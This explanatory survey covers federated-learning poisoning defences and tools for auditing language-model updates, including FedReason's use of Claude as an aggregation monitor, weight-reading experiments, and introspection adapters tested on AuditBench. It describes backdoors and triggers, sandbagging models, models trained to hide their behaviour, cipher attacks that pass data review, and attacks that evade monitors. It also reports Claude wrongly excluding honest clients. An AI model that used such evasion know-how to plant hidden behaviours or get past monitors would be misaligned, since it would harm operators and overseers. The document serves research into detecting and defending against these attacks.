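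At these levels, sampling protects the model. If a server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. With a robust rule, no attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues tried at realistic levels lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and simple norm clipping did as well as rules that need more computation. They also ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. These attacks did not affect Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and they lowered accuracy under norm clipping by less than five points.

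Their case for using no defence is weaker. In one place they report that, under plain averaging, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients cut accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 73.4%, which would be a serious loss for any product. In another, they report that it lowered accuracy by about two points.

The argument also has two large gaps. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks meant to lower accuracy, not backdoors, and their numbers are for networks of phones. For a federation of up to a hundred banks or hospitals, they found data poisoning ineffective, but they dismissed model poisoning without testing it because they considered it unlikely given contracts and professional IT staff. *BadSampler* (2024), a later attack paper, adopts their realistic ranges as its test conditions.

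Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers both kinds of attack. It runs 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and either similar or differing client data, for 2,040 combinations. The table gives averages for some of the rules. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Success of data poisoning attacks, MNIST |
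|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

The last column, which consists mostly of backdoors, partly settles the dispute. Norm clipping gives real protection against attacks on accuracy, as Shejwalkar and colleagues found, but almost none against backdoors. Krum shows the reverse pattern on MNIST, where it did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning but cut the success of the other attacks by more than half.

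FLTrust performed best, helped by a server dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. When client data differed, it was the only defence whose accuracy under model poisoning averaged near 80% across both datasets. The next best averaged about 66%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defences are robust in that case.

These averages probably understate what a careful attacker could do. The attack by Baruch and colleagues was very damaging in 2019 but barely affected CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, where accuracy averaged 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a setting that needs tuning by hand, and a real attacker would have good reason to tune it.

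The risk therefore depends on the deployment. For a keyboard with millions of users, clipping takes little compute and is probably sufficient against vandalism. A group of ten organisations fine-tuning a language model has much less protection, because one compromised member makes up 10% of the clients and takes part in most rounds. That member may have trained in good faith on text that someone else poisoned.

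### Defences tested against attackers who know them

Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the aggregation rule, its settings and all the honest updates before it submits its own. With this attacker, they broke 13 existing defences, including Krum and FLAME, using at most four malicious clients out of 20 and sometimes only one.

Their remedy lets small deviations pass the screen and cleans the model afterwards. The server combines the updates with a rule such as Krum or FLAME, then briefly fine-tunes the result on trusted reference data. A strongly planted backdoor requires a large deviation, which the screen should stop, and a weakly planted one tends to disappear with a little clean training. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the server used 2,000 clean examples, fewer than the average client's 2,400. The three best combinations withstood every attack. It remains a conjecture that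 no deviation is both small enough to pass the screen and large enough to survive the cleaning. The cleaning step also raises no alarm, so the operator doesn't find out who attacked or what the backdoor did.

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each client did its assigned work, rather than comparing clients with one another. A client first publishes cryptographic commitments to its training examples and to each gradient, which fix these values without revealing them. The system then chooses some training steps at random, and a committee recomputes them using secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate jointly on data that none of them can read alone.

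The recomputed gradient never matches exactly, because the secure protocol and the client's graphics processor round numbers differently. OPFL therefore needs to know how large an honest mismatch can be. Before training, the operator runs 100 honest steps both ways and records the differences. For an audited step, let a_j be the absolute difference between the two versions of entry j, and let r_j be that difference divided by the larger of the two entries (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). The committee accepts the step only if

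Q_p(a) ≤ A_p and Q_p(r) ≤ R_p for every percentile p on a fixed list, and max a_j ≤ M

Here Q_p(a) is the p-th percentile of the differences, and the list runs from the 2nd percentile to the 98th. Each limit is the largest value seen in the honest runs multiplied by a safety factor, such as 3 or 4. The final condition catches a large change to a few entries, which the percentiles could miss.

Su and colleagues tested this rule on a small image classifier called LeNet, on the language model BERT and on Qwen3 0.6B, training the last two with LoRA. It rejected every reused, reversed, enlarged or mislabelled gradient and no honest ones. They then built attacks that searched for a harmful gradient each rule would accept, with 200 attempts per model:

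| Check | Attack success, LeNet | Attack success, BERT | Attack success, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| Limit on Euclidean norm | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7% |
| Limit on largest entry | 99.5% | 37.5% | 32% |
| OPFL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No successes in 200 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, but the result differs sharply from those for the size limits. OPFL can be much stricter because its tolerance depends on rounding error, whereas a screen that compares clients has to allow for all the variation in their data. With only 20 calibration steps, however, OPFL's rule rejected 32% of honest BERT steps when the inputs were twice as long as those in calibration. It rejected none with 100 calibration steps.

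The attack results above assume an audit of every step, but the computing time this requires is an obstacle. Checking all 5,000 gradients in a test with five clients took an estimated 1,920 seconds, for a version of LeNet about a ten-thousandth the size of Qwen3 0.6B. Auditing 1% of the steps cut this to 19.5 seconds, excluding communication, commitments and calibration. At that rate, a client that cheats in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of getting caught, but one that cheats once has a 1% chance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single round can be enough to plant a backdoor. OPFL relies on clients losing a deposit if they fail an audit, which may not deter someone who values the backdoor more than the money.

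OPFL also does not stop data poisoning, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. A client that commits to poisoned examples and trains on them faithfully will pass every audit. Forcing attackers to work through data still helps, because they then need far more clients, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found. But the two clients in Dogani and colleagues' simulation backdoored Llama 2 by training on poisoned text, so OPFL would presumably have accepted their updates.

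A statistic can show that an update is unusual, and recomputation can show that it came from the data the client committed to, but neither shows what the model learns from it. If one honest client and two attackers all submit 0.7, telling them apart requires looking at the data behind the updates or at how the model behaves afterward.

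## Having a language model inspect the numbers of an update

The operator of a federated server has to choose an aggregation rule before knowing whether its clients are malicious, unusual or both. A language model could instead examine the updates as they arrive and pick or write a rule to suit them.

### How FedReason chooses a rule

*FedReason*, published in November 2026, tests this idea directly. In each run, ten clients trained an image classifier with about 11 million weights for 60 rounds. The server called Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, in the first round and every ten rounds after that. Each call had the same steps:

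1. The server copies the shared model, every client's weights and update, and details such as each client's number of examples into a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code.
2. Claude writes Python code to analyse them. It reads only what the code prints, up to 6,000 characters at a time. That is room for fewer than 1,000 individual weights, so it works mostly with summary statistics.
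3. Claude may score up to six candidate models on 500 labelled reference images that the server holds.
4. Claude submits a short program that combines the clients' updates into a new shared model, along with its reasons and some notes for the next call.
5. The server tries the program on the current round and, if it works, uses it until the next call.

Claude can start with a ready-made function that prints the size of each update, its cosine similarity with the average of the other clients' updates, and the classes whose output weights changed most. These classes partly reveal what data a client holds, because training changes the output weights differently for classes that are in the client's data than for classes that aren't.

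The server rejects a program's output if it has the wrong shape, contains invalid numbers or moves the model's weights more than ten times as far as the largest client update. It then uses plain averaging for that round. These checks catch broken code, but a program that relied entirely on an attacker's update would still pass them. In 24 runs, the server never had to fall back on averaging.

A run with six calls cost $0.79 in fees on average, and each call took about 41 seconds. Together the calls added about four minutes to a 16-minute training run. The fees don't grow with the number of weights, because Claude reads only the printed statistics. A server with thousands of clients per round would have to summarise them in groups first, and nobody has tested how well that works.

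### Results against two simple attacks

The attack tests used CIFAR-10, with three of the ten clients malicious from the first round. Sign-flipping clients tripled their reversed updates. Label-flipping clients trained normally but on wrong labels, with the first class swapped for the last, the second for the second-last and so on. The accuracies under attack are averages of two runs with different random seeds:

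| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.3% | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Median | 84.9% | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.1% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| Krum | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| FLTrust | 87.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| FedReason | 87.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

With ten classes, 10% is no better than guessing. Krum did about equally badly in all three columns because it keeps one client's update out of ten, and the clients held different mixes of images.

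FedReason did far better than the rules that only compare clients with one another, but it lost to FLTrust in all four pairs of runs, by about one percentage point on average. Both methods used the same 500 images. FLTrust trains on them, whereas Claude only used them to score models. An operator who can't train on the server might therefore prefer the language model, but these results give an operator who can train there no reason to pay for one.

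The experiment also included a control that used the reference images to pick the best of three candidate models in each round. It scored 10.0% under sign flipping. All three candidates were versions of plain averaging, so we cannot tell from this control whether picking the best of several robust rules would have worked as well as Claude did. Comparing Claude with that method would have been more informative, and the method needs no language model.

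### How Claude found the attackers

In one of the sign-flipping runs, the ready-made statistics wrongly flagged all seven honest clients, because each client's update had a negative cosine with the average of the others. For example, suppose a model has one weight, seven honest clients each submit 1, and three attackers each submit −3. For an honest client, the average of the other nine updates is (6 − 9)/9 = −0.33, so the honest client's update appears to point the wrong way.

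Claude noticed that three updates were about three times the median size, had positive cosines with one another, and had a cosine of about −0.2 with the average of the other seven. It concluded that the three clients who sent them were coordinating an attack. It then replaced the misleading statistic with the median of a client's cosines with each of the other clients. In the one-weight example, that median is 1 for every honest client and −1 for every attacker, because large updates no longer affect the statistic more than small ones.

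The reference images had almost no effect on this decision. A model that left out the three suspects scored 12.6% on the images and plain averaging scored 11.4%, a difference Claude attributed to noise. In both sign-flipping runs, Claude's programs excluded all three attackers starting in the first round and never excluded an honest client.

The program that Claude submitted is an ordinary statistical screen. Let c_i be client i's median cosine with the others. The program excludes the client if

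‖u_i‖ > 3 · median(‖u‖), or c_i < 0 and c_i < median(c) − 0.05

It also excludes clients that it has flagged in at least three rounds and at least half of all rounds so far. It then shrinks any remaining update that exceeds the median size and averages the remaining updates, weighting each client by its number of examples.

This program handles the two versions of the seven-client example much as the older rules do. When the attackers submit −3, their updates pass the size test, since 3 is less than three times the median size of 1.1, but fail the cosine test. The program then shrinks the largest of the other five updates, averages all five, and returns 0.92. When the attackers submit 0.7, all seven updates pass and the program returns 0.81, which is lower than the plain average of 0.93 because the program shrinks the larger honest updates.

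Label flipping took longer to detect. In one run, the first program excluded one attacker from round 5 on because of its update's size. At round 11 Claude excluded the other two, noting that the three attackers' updates resembled one another and had changed the output layer unusually much. The reference images did help here, since the attackers' models on their own scored between 5.6% and 13.4%, while the model of an honest client with unbalanced data scored 37.6%. In the other run, the program excluded all three attackers from round 11, readmitted them at round 20, and excluded them permanently after the next call. FLTrust took until round 32 or 33 on average to exclude every label flipper, but ended with higher accuracy.

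The tests did not include attackers who knew about the system and shaped their updates to pass its checks. Claude writes the exact thresholds during training, so they would be hard to predict, which may offer some protection. But an attacker could guess the general form of the checks. Of the 120 programs in the main experiments, 98% limited the size of updates and 91% gave less weight to clients whose updates differed in direction from the rest. Fenaux and colleagues' attacks defeated fixed rules built from these same methods.

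The tests did not include backdoors either. Both attacks lower accuracy, which is what the reference images are used to measure, but a competent backdoor would barely change those scores.

### When the model misreads the evidence

The best evidence for FedReason is that its programs adapted to whether attackers were present. In 12 runs where clients had differing data and none was malicious, no program gave any client zero weight, and accuracy was on average 1.26 points higher than with plain averaging. In the four runs with attackers, the programs excluded clients in 225 of 240 rounds. The operator did not have to specify which situation applied, although Claude was told in its instructions that clients might be skewed, limited in computing power or malicious.

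To find out what this depends on, the researchers removed parts of the system. They made one run of each version, all with the same random seed, very uneven client data and no attackers:

| Version | Final accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.1% | none |
| Full system | 73.8% | $1.22 |
| More reasoning per call | 73.9% | $1.80 |
| Calls every five rounds | 70.2% | $1.78 |
| No access to weights | 67.9% | $0.48 |
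| No reference images | 38.8% | $0.55 |

The drop to 38.8% came from one method, which appeared in an example program in Claude's instructions. It gives clients more influence over a class in the output layer if their weights suggest that they have trained on that class. Without the reference images, Claude adopted this method in the first round and kept it for the whole run, even though accuracy was close to guessing for much of the first 40 rounds. Claude did not recognize from the weights alone that its own program was doing harm, and at round 51 it described the method as "the proven policy". In one run of the full system, Claude made the same mistake but dropped the method at round 11, because the reference images showed that accuracy had stalled.

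The six-point loss without access to weights is harder to interpret. The full system's accuracy in this setting ranged from 62.5% to 73.8% across three seeds, so a six-point difference in one run may be mostly luck. Claude also partly got around the restriction by requesting averages that put all the weight on one client and scoring those on the reference images. None of these runs had attackers, so they don't show how much either source of information contributes to detection.

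Claude's most serious error was to falsely accuse two clients of label flipping. This happened in another experiment without attackers, where some clients trained narrower versions of the classifier, as devices with less computing power might. Claude accused two of these clients because their updates made the classifier much less likely to answer "truck". Neither client had any pictures of trucks, and honest training on such data also has this effect. The programs excluded the two clients in 36 of the last 40 rounds.

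Claude never corrected this because the evidence it could see seemed to confirm it. Excluding the two clients raised accuracy on the reference images of trucks. But the server tested only the full-width classifier on those images, and excluding the clients damaged the half-width version that they trained. That version was 53% to 54% accurate at the recorded rounds when the clients were excluded, and 58.5% and 63.4% accurate when they were included. In the other run with the same setup, it finished at 79.1%.

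By contrast, Claude fixed several mistakes that left traces in its logs. It found a bug in one of its programs from an error message, and it noticed that it had wrongly excluded an honest client during one of the label-flipping runs. *FedReason* recommends treating an exclusion as a hypothesis that needs other evidence, and reading the program that ran rather than relying on the model's stated reasons. An operator should also test every version of the model it serves, which would have exposed the error Claude missed.

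### Other systems that choose the rule

*FedReason* describes three other systems in which a language model chooses how to combine updates. In Helmsman, several language model agents design a complete federated learning system from a written specification and refine it in simulation before deployment. In FL-MAESTRO, agents set the aggregation rule during training, along with how clients communicate and what resources each one uses. Pang and colleagues use a language model to infer a suitable rule from a description of the data.

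In all of these systems, the language model works from specifications, descriptions of clients and data, and summary measures such as accuracy, not from the weights themselves. A poisoned update that leaves those measures unchanged would therefore not affect the model's choice, and any protection would have to come from the rule the model had already chosen.

Choosing a rule automatically does not require a language model. FedStrategist learns by trial and error which robust rule to use in each round, based on statistics about the updates. *Agentic Federated Learning* (Bhaskar, Binu and Minimol, 2026) uses fixed thresholds. The server calculates the variance of the updates' sizes, then uses plain averaging if the variance is below 0.05, the median if it is between 0.05 and 0.20, and the trimmed mean if it is above 0.20.

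This check requires almost no resources, but it is easy to fool. A sign-flipping client could submit the exact opposite of its honest update without changing the update's size, and the server would keep whatever rule it was using. The server also favours clients with high quality scores, which the clients calculate from their own reported accuracy. Claude's program compares directions as well as sizes, so it would have a better chance of detecting sign flipping. A fixed program could make the same comparison, though, so a language model's main advantage is that nobody has to decide beforehand which statistics will matter.

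### Reading weights without running code

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which inspired FedReason, suggests a more ambitious monitor that reads the weights themselves. In the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the weights of small neural networks as plain text and had no tools. In one case it read 17,253 weights and correctly answered, with 99% confidence, that the network played the video game Breakout. If language models could do this for large networks, a reviewer might be able to ask one what an update does.

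Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. Both models' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models were using information in the weights.

But the task was easier than it sounds, because the networks took a grid of squares as input and the prompt stated which inputs represented the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of Python turn the first layer into a picture of the game, with Breakout's paddle visible along the bottom row. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, Astra reliably identified where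 things were on the board but missed most of the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole. They point out that an audit would need to catch this kind of behaviour.

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, largely because it stopped getting stuck in loops. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Astra did this by writing Python programs, not by reading raw weights. That is a fair criticism of the claim, but Astra's success with programs is encouraging for monitoring, since monitors have no reason to work without tools. The result also shows that changing a tiny share of a model's weights can greatly change its behaviour, so the number of altered weights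 is a poor guide to how much an update matters.

A language model that reads raw weights can make confident mistakes. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Claude's arithmetic was often good. It worked out that one network had been trained for only about three steps, and it found that the outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier fell into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different outputs. Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes in their usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.6% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos.

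Claude made the same kind of mistake in FedReason, where it measured something real in the weights, misinterpreted it, and falsely accused two honest clients. Giving it tools to calculate more statistics would not necessarily prevent this, because it had such tools when it made the accusation.

A few experiments come closer to reviewing an update. In each trial Astra had to say which of two language models, or which of two LoRA adapters, was the bad one. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports the result for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from the MIT experiments. Goworek and colleagues ran the other tests, using language models with 190 million weights and adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B:

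| What Astra had to identify from raw weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A sycophantic model | 0 of 4 |
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 |

Guessing would be right half the time, and would get at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six. The result for lying and scamming adapters is stronger, since guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. But the 32 trials reused two harmless adapters and two malicious ones, so Astra may have picked up on quirks of those four. All these tests are also easier than a real review, because Astra knew that one of the two adapters was bad. A reviewer usually has a single update that may be harmless, and these experiments did not measure the false positive rate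 in that situation.

The perfect score may not carry over to other attacks or to ordinary model updates. The poison trained the model to produce gibberish whenever the keyword "SUDO" appeared, and the gibberish included tokens that almost never occur in normal text. Astra detected that the poisoned model, unlike the clean one, had learned something about those tokens, and it misidentified them as the trigger. An attack whose harmful output used ordinary words would probably leave no such trace. The two models had also been trained separately from the start, so they differed far more than a model normally differs from its updated version.

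Astra did better when it could see the models' attention patterns as well as their weights. It picked the sycophantic model in all three pairs after viewing these patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others, for texts of its choice. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is only a hint that observing a model in operation helps. In the tests with poisoned models and adapters, Astra had only the weights and never found a trigger or described the harmful behaviour, so a reviewer had nothing to check even when its answer was correct.

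## Training a changed model to describe its own change

A description such as "this model adds a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes" is more useful to a reviewer than a verdict of "malicious", because the reviewer can check it by asking the model for a few fish recipes. Researchers have tried to produce such descriptions with verbalisers, which are models trained to turn weight differences or a model's internal values into text. The most direct approach is to train the changed model itself to answer questions about what it has learned.

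### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, begin with one base model and fine-tune many copies of it, each with a different behaviour that they chose. This gives them the right answer to a question about each copy. If a copy learned to bring up Harry Potter, the answer to "What topic have you been trained on?" is "Harry Potter". They then train a single LoRA adapter, A, which they attach to every copy in turn. The loss is

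L(A) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t log P(y_i,t | q, earlier tokens of y_i; M_i + A)

Here n is the number of copies, M_i is copy i, q is the question, and y_i,t is token t of the correct answer for that copy. A correct token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training updates only A and leaves the copies frozen. Since the question is always the same, A can reach a low loss only by making each copy's answer depend on what that copy learned. A reviewer can then attach A to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the same question.

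In the main test, each copy had a hidden topic, such as American basketball, that it mentioned only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is" and three particular digits. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these copies, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100, which had unfamiliar topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The adapter scored 4.76 on Qwen3-4B and 4.82 on Gemma3-4B, while the fine-tuned models scored 1.21 and 1.12 when asked directly. The adapter did about as well as a method that asked the model 20 questions with the trigger included, which a real reviewer would not have.

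The adapter also worked on triggers that were not in its training data. When the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message, it still scored 4.58. It worked on LoRA fine-tunes of higher rank than those in its training set, and on fine-tunes that changed all the weights, though less well for Qwen3-4B.

It failed completely on a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues built a second set of fine-tunes, each trained on 100 made-up news stories about one event, and a second adapter that had to state the headline behind them. They then tried each adapter on the other's test set:

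| Method | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | News, Qwen3-4B | News, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was barely better than no adapter on kinds of change other than the kind it was trained on. This is a serious problem for a reviewer, who does not know beforehand what kind of change an attacker has made.

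### Why the trigger stays hidden

The adapter that named the topics could not have helped a reviewer find the three digits that trigger them. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter on the same fine-tunes to state the digits instead of the topic, and it got 0 of 100 right on each of the five models they tried. Random guessing would be right about once in a thousand attempts.

Their explanation is that a backdoored model contains something like a test of the input, followed by a behaviour. The adapter can name the behaviour by bypassing the test and setting off some version of it, but to name the trigger it has to work backwards from the test to an input that would pass. They compare this to a short program that returns "yes" only if a cryptographic hash of its input equals a stored value. Because the hash is practically impossible to reverse, someone reading the program can see that "yes"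 is a possible output but can't work out which input produces it.

Goel and colleagues admit that this is partly speculation. The analogy also exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, since anyone who knew the format could try all 1,000 three-digit codes. The adapter has to answer immediately without trying any inputs, so adding a search might help. But a search needs some idea of where to look, and a real attacker would not limit the trigger to three digits.

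Another experiment suggests that a change can be easy to reproduce but hard to interpret. In the LessWrong discussion of *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, the researchers describe training a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors placed before the input, to make the original model imitate a fine-tuned one. The imitation was close, but the soft prompt resembled neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour.

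Semantic triggers, such as a subject that the user brings up, may be easier for a model to state than arbitrary codes. *LoRAcles* trains language models to take the weights of a LoRA adapter as input and answer questions about them, and reports the first non-trivial success at stating semantic triggers. This may be because a model has already learned words for a subject, while an arbitrary code is unrelated to anything else it has learned.

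### How much a description can contain

Goel and colleagues' adapter works inside the running model, whereas in some experiments GPT-6 Astra read the weights as plain text. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on the harder task of reconstructing instruction documents from LoRA adapters that encode them for Qwen3-8B.

One of their methods, which treats the weights as data, recovered 22.7% of the key instructions. However, it recovered 22.5% when they gave it the adapter for a different document, so it was mostly writing instructions that would suit many documents. Methods that ran the adapted model recovered 39% to 44%, but only 1.3% to 1.5% with the wrong adapter. Swadha and colleagues point out that a weight change affects the output only through its product with the activations, the vectors of internal values that a model computes at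 each layer and token. A method that reads the weights has to learn to simulate this multiplication, whereas the network does it automatically when it runs.

These results come from adapters that had stored the document's text during training. When an adapter had only learned to behave as the document instructed, the trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. This figure is more relevant to a reviewer, because poisoned data usually demonstrates a behaviour without describing it. Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on demonstrations, but their adapter named the topics well. A verbaliser can therefore recover a short label for a behaviour, but probably not its detailed conditions and exceptions.

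### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tried to overcome the lack of transfer. They kept the basic method but used a much larger model (Llama 3.3 70B), a wider range of behaviours and an extra training stage.

They built 682 fine-tunes in eight categories. Some have a harmless quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Others have a backdoor or play a harmful character who downplays fire risks. Others sandbag (deliberately perform below their ability) unless the user supplies a password. One category hides a harmful behaviour among harmless distractions. The backdoor datasets also contain wrong triggers followed by normal answers, to stop the adapter from relying on superficial clues.

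The first training stage uses the same loss as Diff Interpretation Tuning, with many differently worded questions. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers:

1. The researchers hold back 10% of the behaviours from the first stage, attach the adapter to those fine-tunes and collect its answers.
2. A language model grades each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it matches the true behaviour.
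3. The researchers pair answers that scored at least 7 with answers that scored at least two points lower. They also pair true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.
4. They train the adapter to favour the better answer, y⁺, over the worse one, y⁻.

The standard DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the probability of an answer under the adapter in training, π₀ is its probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. The first stage only teaches the adapter correct descriptions, while this one also teaches it to avoid plausible wrong ones.

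Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of their three changes. They measure the verbalisation rate, the share of answers that correctly describe the behaviour. The rate on unfamiliar behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

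Adding training categories mainly improves detection of the kinds of behaviour that a developer has already thought of. For the 14-billion-weight model, going from one category to seven raised the verbalisation rate from 20.5% to 64.4% on behaviours from the training categories. On AuditBench, a separate benchmark, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

### Testing on models trained not to confess

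*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, mixed with ordinary chats. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing evaluations in which the model behaved that way.

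Many of these models readily admitted to their behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. An automated red team obtained confessions, and a language model rewrote the answers to remove them. The researchers trained half of the models on the rewritten answers. For the rest they used KTO, which also trains a model away from the original confessions. This gives four versions of each behaviour.

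To compare auditing tools, they had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model 16 times, using ordinary chat and one additional tool. The agent then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched. In the table, the figures for the introspection adapter and the activation oracle come from Shenoy and colleagues, and the others from Sheshadri and colleagues:

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
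|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | Makes the model describe its own behaviour | 59% |
| Text completion | Has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Supplies the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Activation oracle | Translates the model's activations into text | 44% |
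| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

Shenoy and colleagues report a clear lead for their adapter, which scored 59% against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that looks inside the model. But text completion scored 58.0%, only about one point behind the adapter. Text completion needs no labelled fine-tunes, only an assistant model to write the openings, so the large upfront effort the adapter requires is hard to justify on these averages alone.

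The results behind the averages differ widely depending on how the models were trained. Text completion revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents. On models trained on transcripts with KTO, none of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A poisoned fine-tuning job normally consists of demonstrations, so the models trained on transcripts are probably the better guide to what a reviewer would face.

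*LoRAcles* also claims the best performance on AuditBench, using a training set of up to 100,000 small LoRA adapters. The researchers trained each adapter on a few ordinary documents and trained the verbaliser to answer questions about those documents, so they didn't have to invent behaviours for the adapters to learn. This suggests that reading the weights directly may work with enough training data, despite Swadha and colleagues' poor results. *LoRAcles* acknowledges that its models tend to make things up and find only the most conspicuous changes. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. A model card for one of these verbalisers, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, warns that grading answers against loosely worded descriptions of the AuditBench behaviours inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

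### Attacks that hide from other checks

Introspection adapters would be most useful against attacks that leave little evidence elsewhere. Shenoy and colleagues tested one such attack on fine-tuning services, in which the customer first teaches the model a cipher using 20,000 harmless examples, then trains it on 317 harmful questions and answers in that cipher. Someone who reads the data sees only harmless text and gibberish. The resulting model refuses harmful requests in plain English but answers them when they are written in the cipher.

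The researchers built nine of these models, each with a different cipher, and collected the adapter's answers to a fixed set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed the answers for each model into five guesses, and the researchers repeated this five times. At least one guess was right in 26 of the 45 runs (57.8%), and the method found the attack at least once in seven of the nine models, even though the adapter's training had included no ciphers and no models trained to stop refusing. The adapter described the loss of refusals but never mentioned the cipher, so a reviewer who tested its description in plain English would have found nothing wrong.

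The scoring was also generous. In one set of guesses that counted as correct, the first was that the model downplays medical emergencies, a claim the adapter often makes up. The second, that it complies uncritically with requests, was right. The fourth was that it refuses harmful requests inconsistently. A reviewer could not have told which of these to believe.

The sandbagging test used two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform, and that ten other detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With an introspection adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. But the details were wrong, and typical answers described failing at a subject unless the user gave a password, as in the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues caution that the adapter may have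 responded to an unrelated similarity between these models and the sandbagging models in its training set. They had no harmless fine-tunes of the 70B model to use as a control.

Another model had learned 52 behaviours that all served the hidden aim of scoring well with a reward model, which grades answers during training. The adapter revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the aim.

### Invented behaviours

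The greatest weakness of introspection adapters as monitors is that they describe behaviours the model does not have. Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate, especially on the original model before any fine-tuning, where many of the reported behaviours came from the adapter's training set. The training makes false positives likely because every fine-tune in it had a behaviour to report, and some of the questions assume one, such as the question of which potentially harmful tendency is most characteristic of the model.

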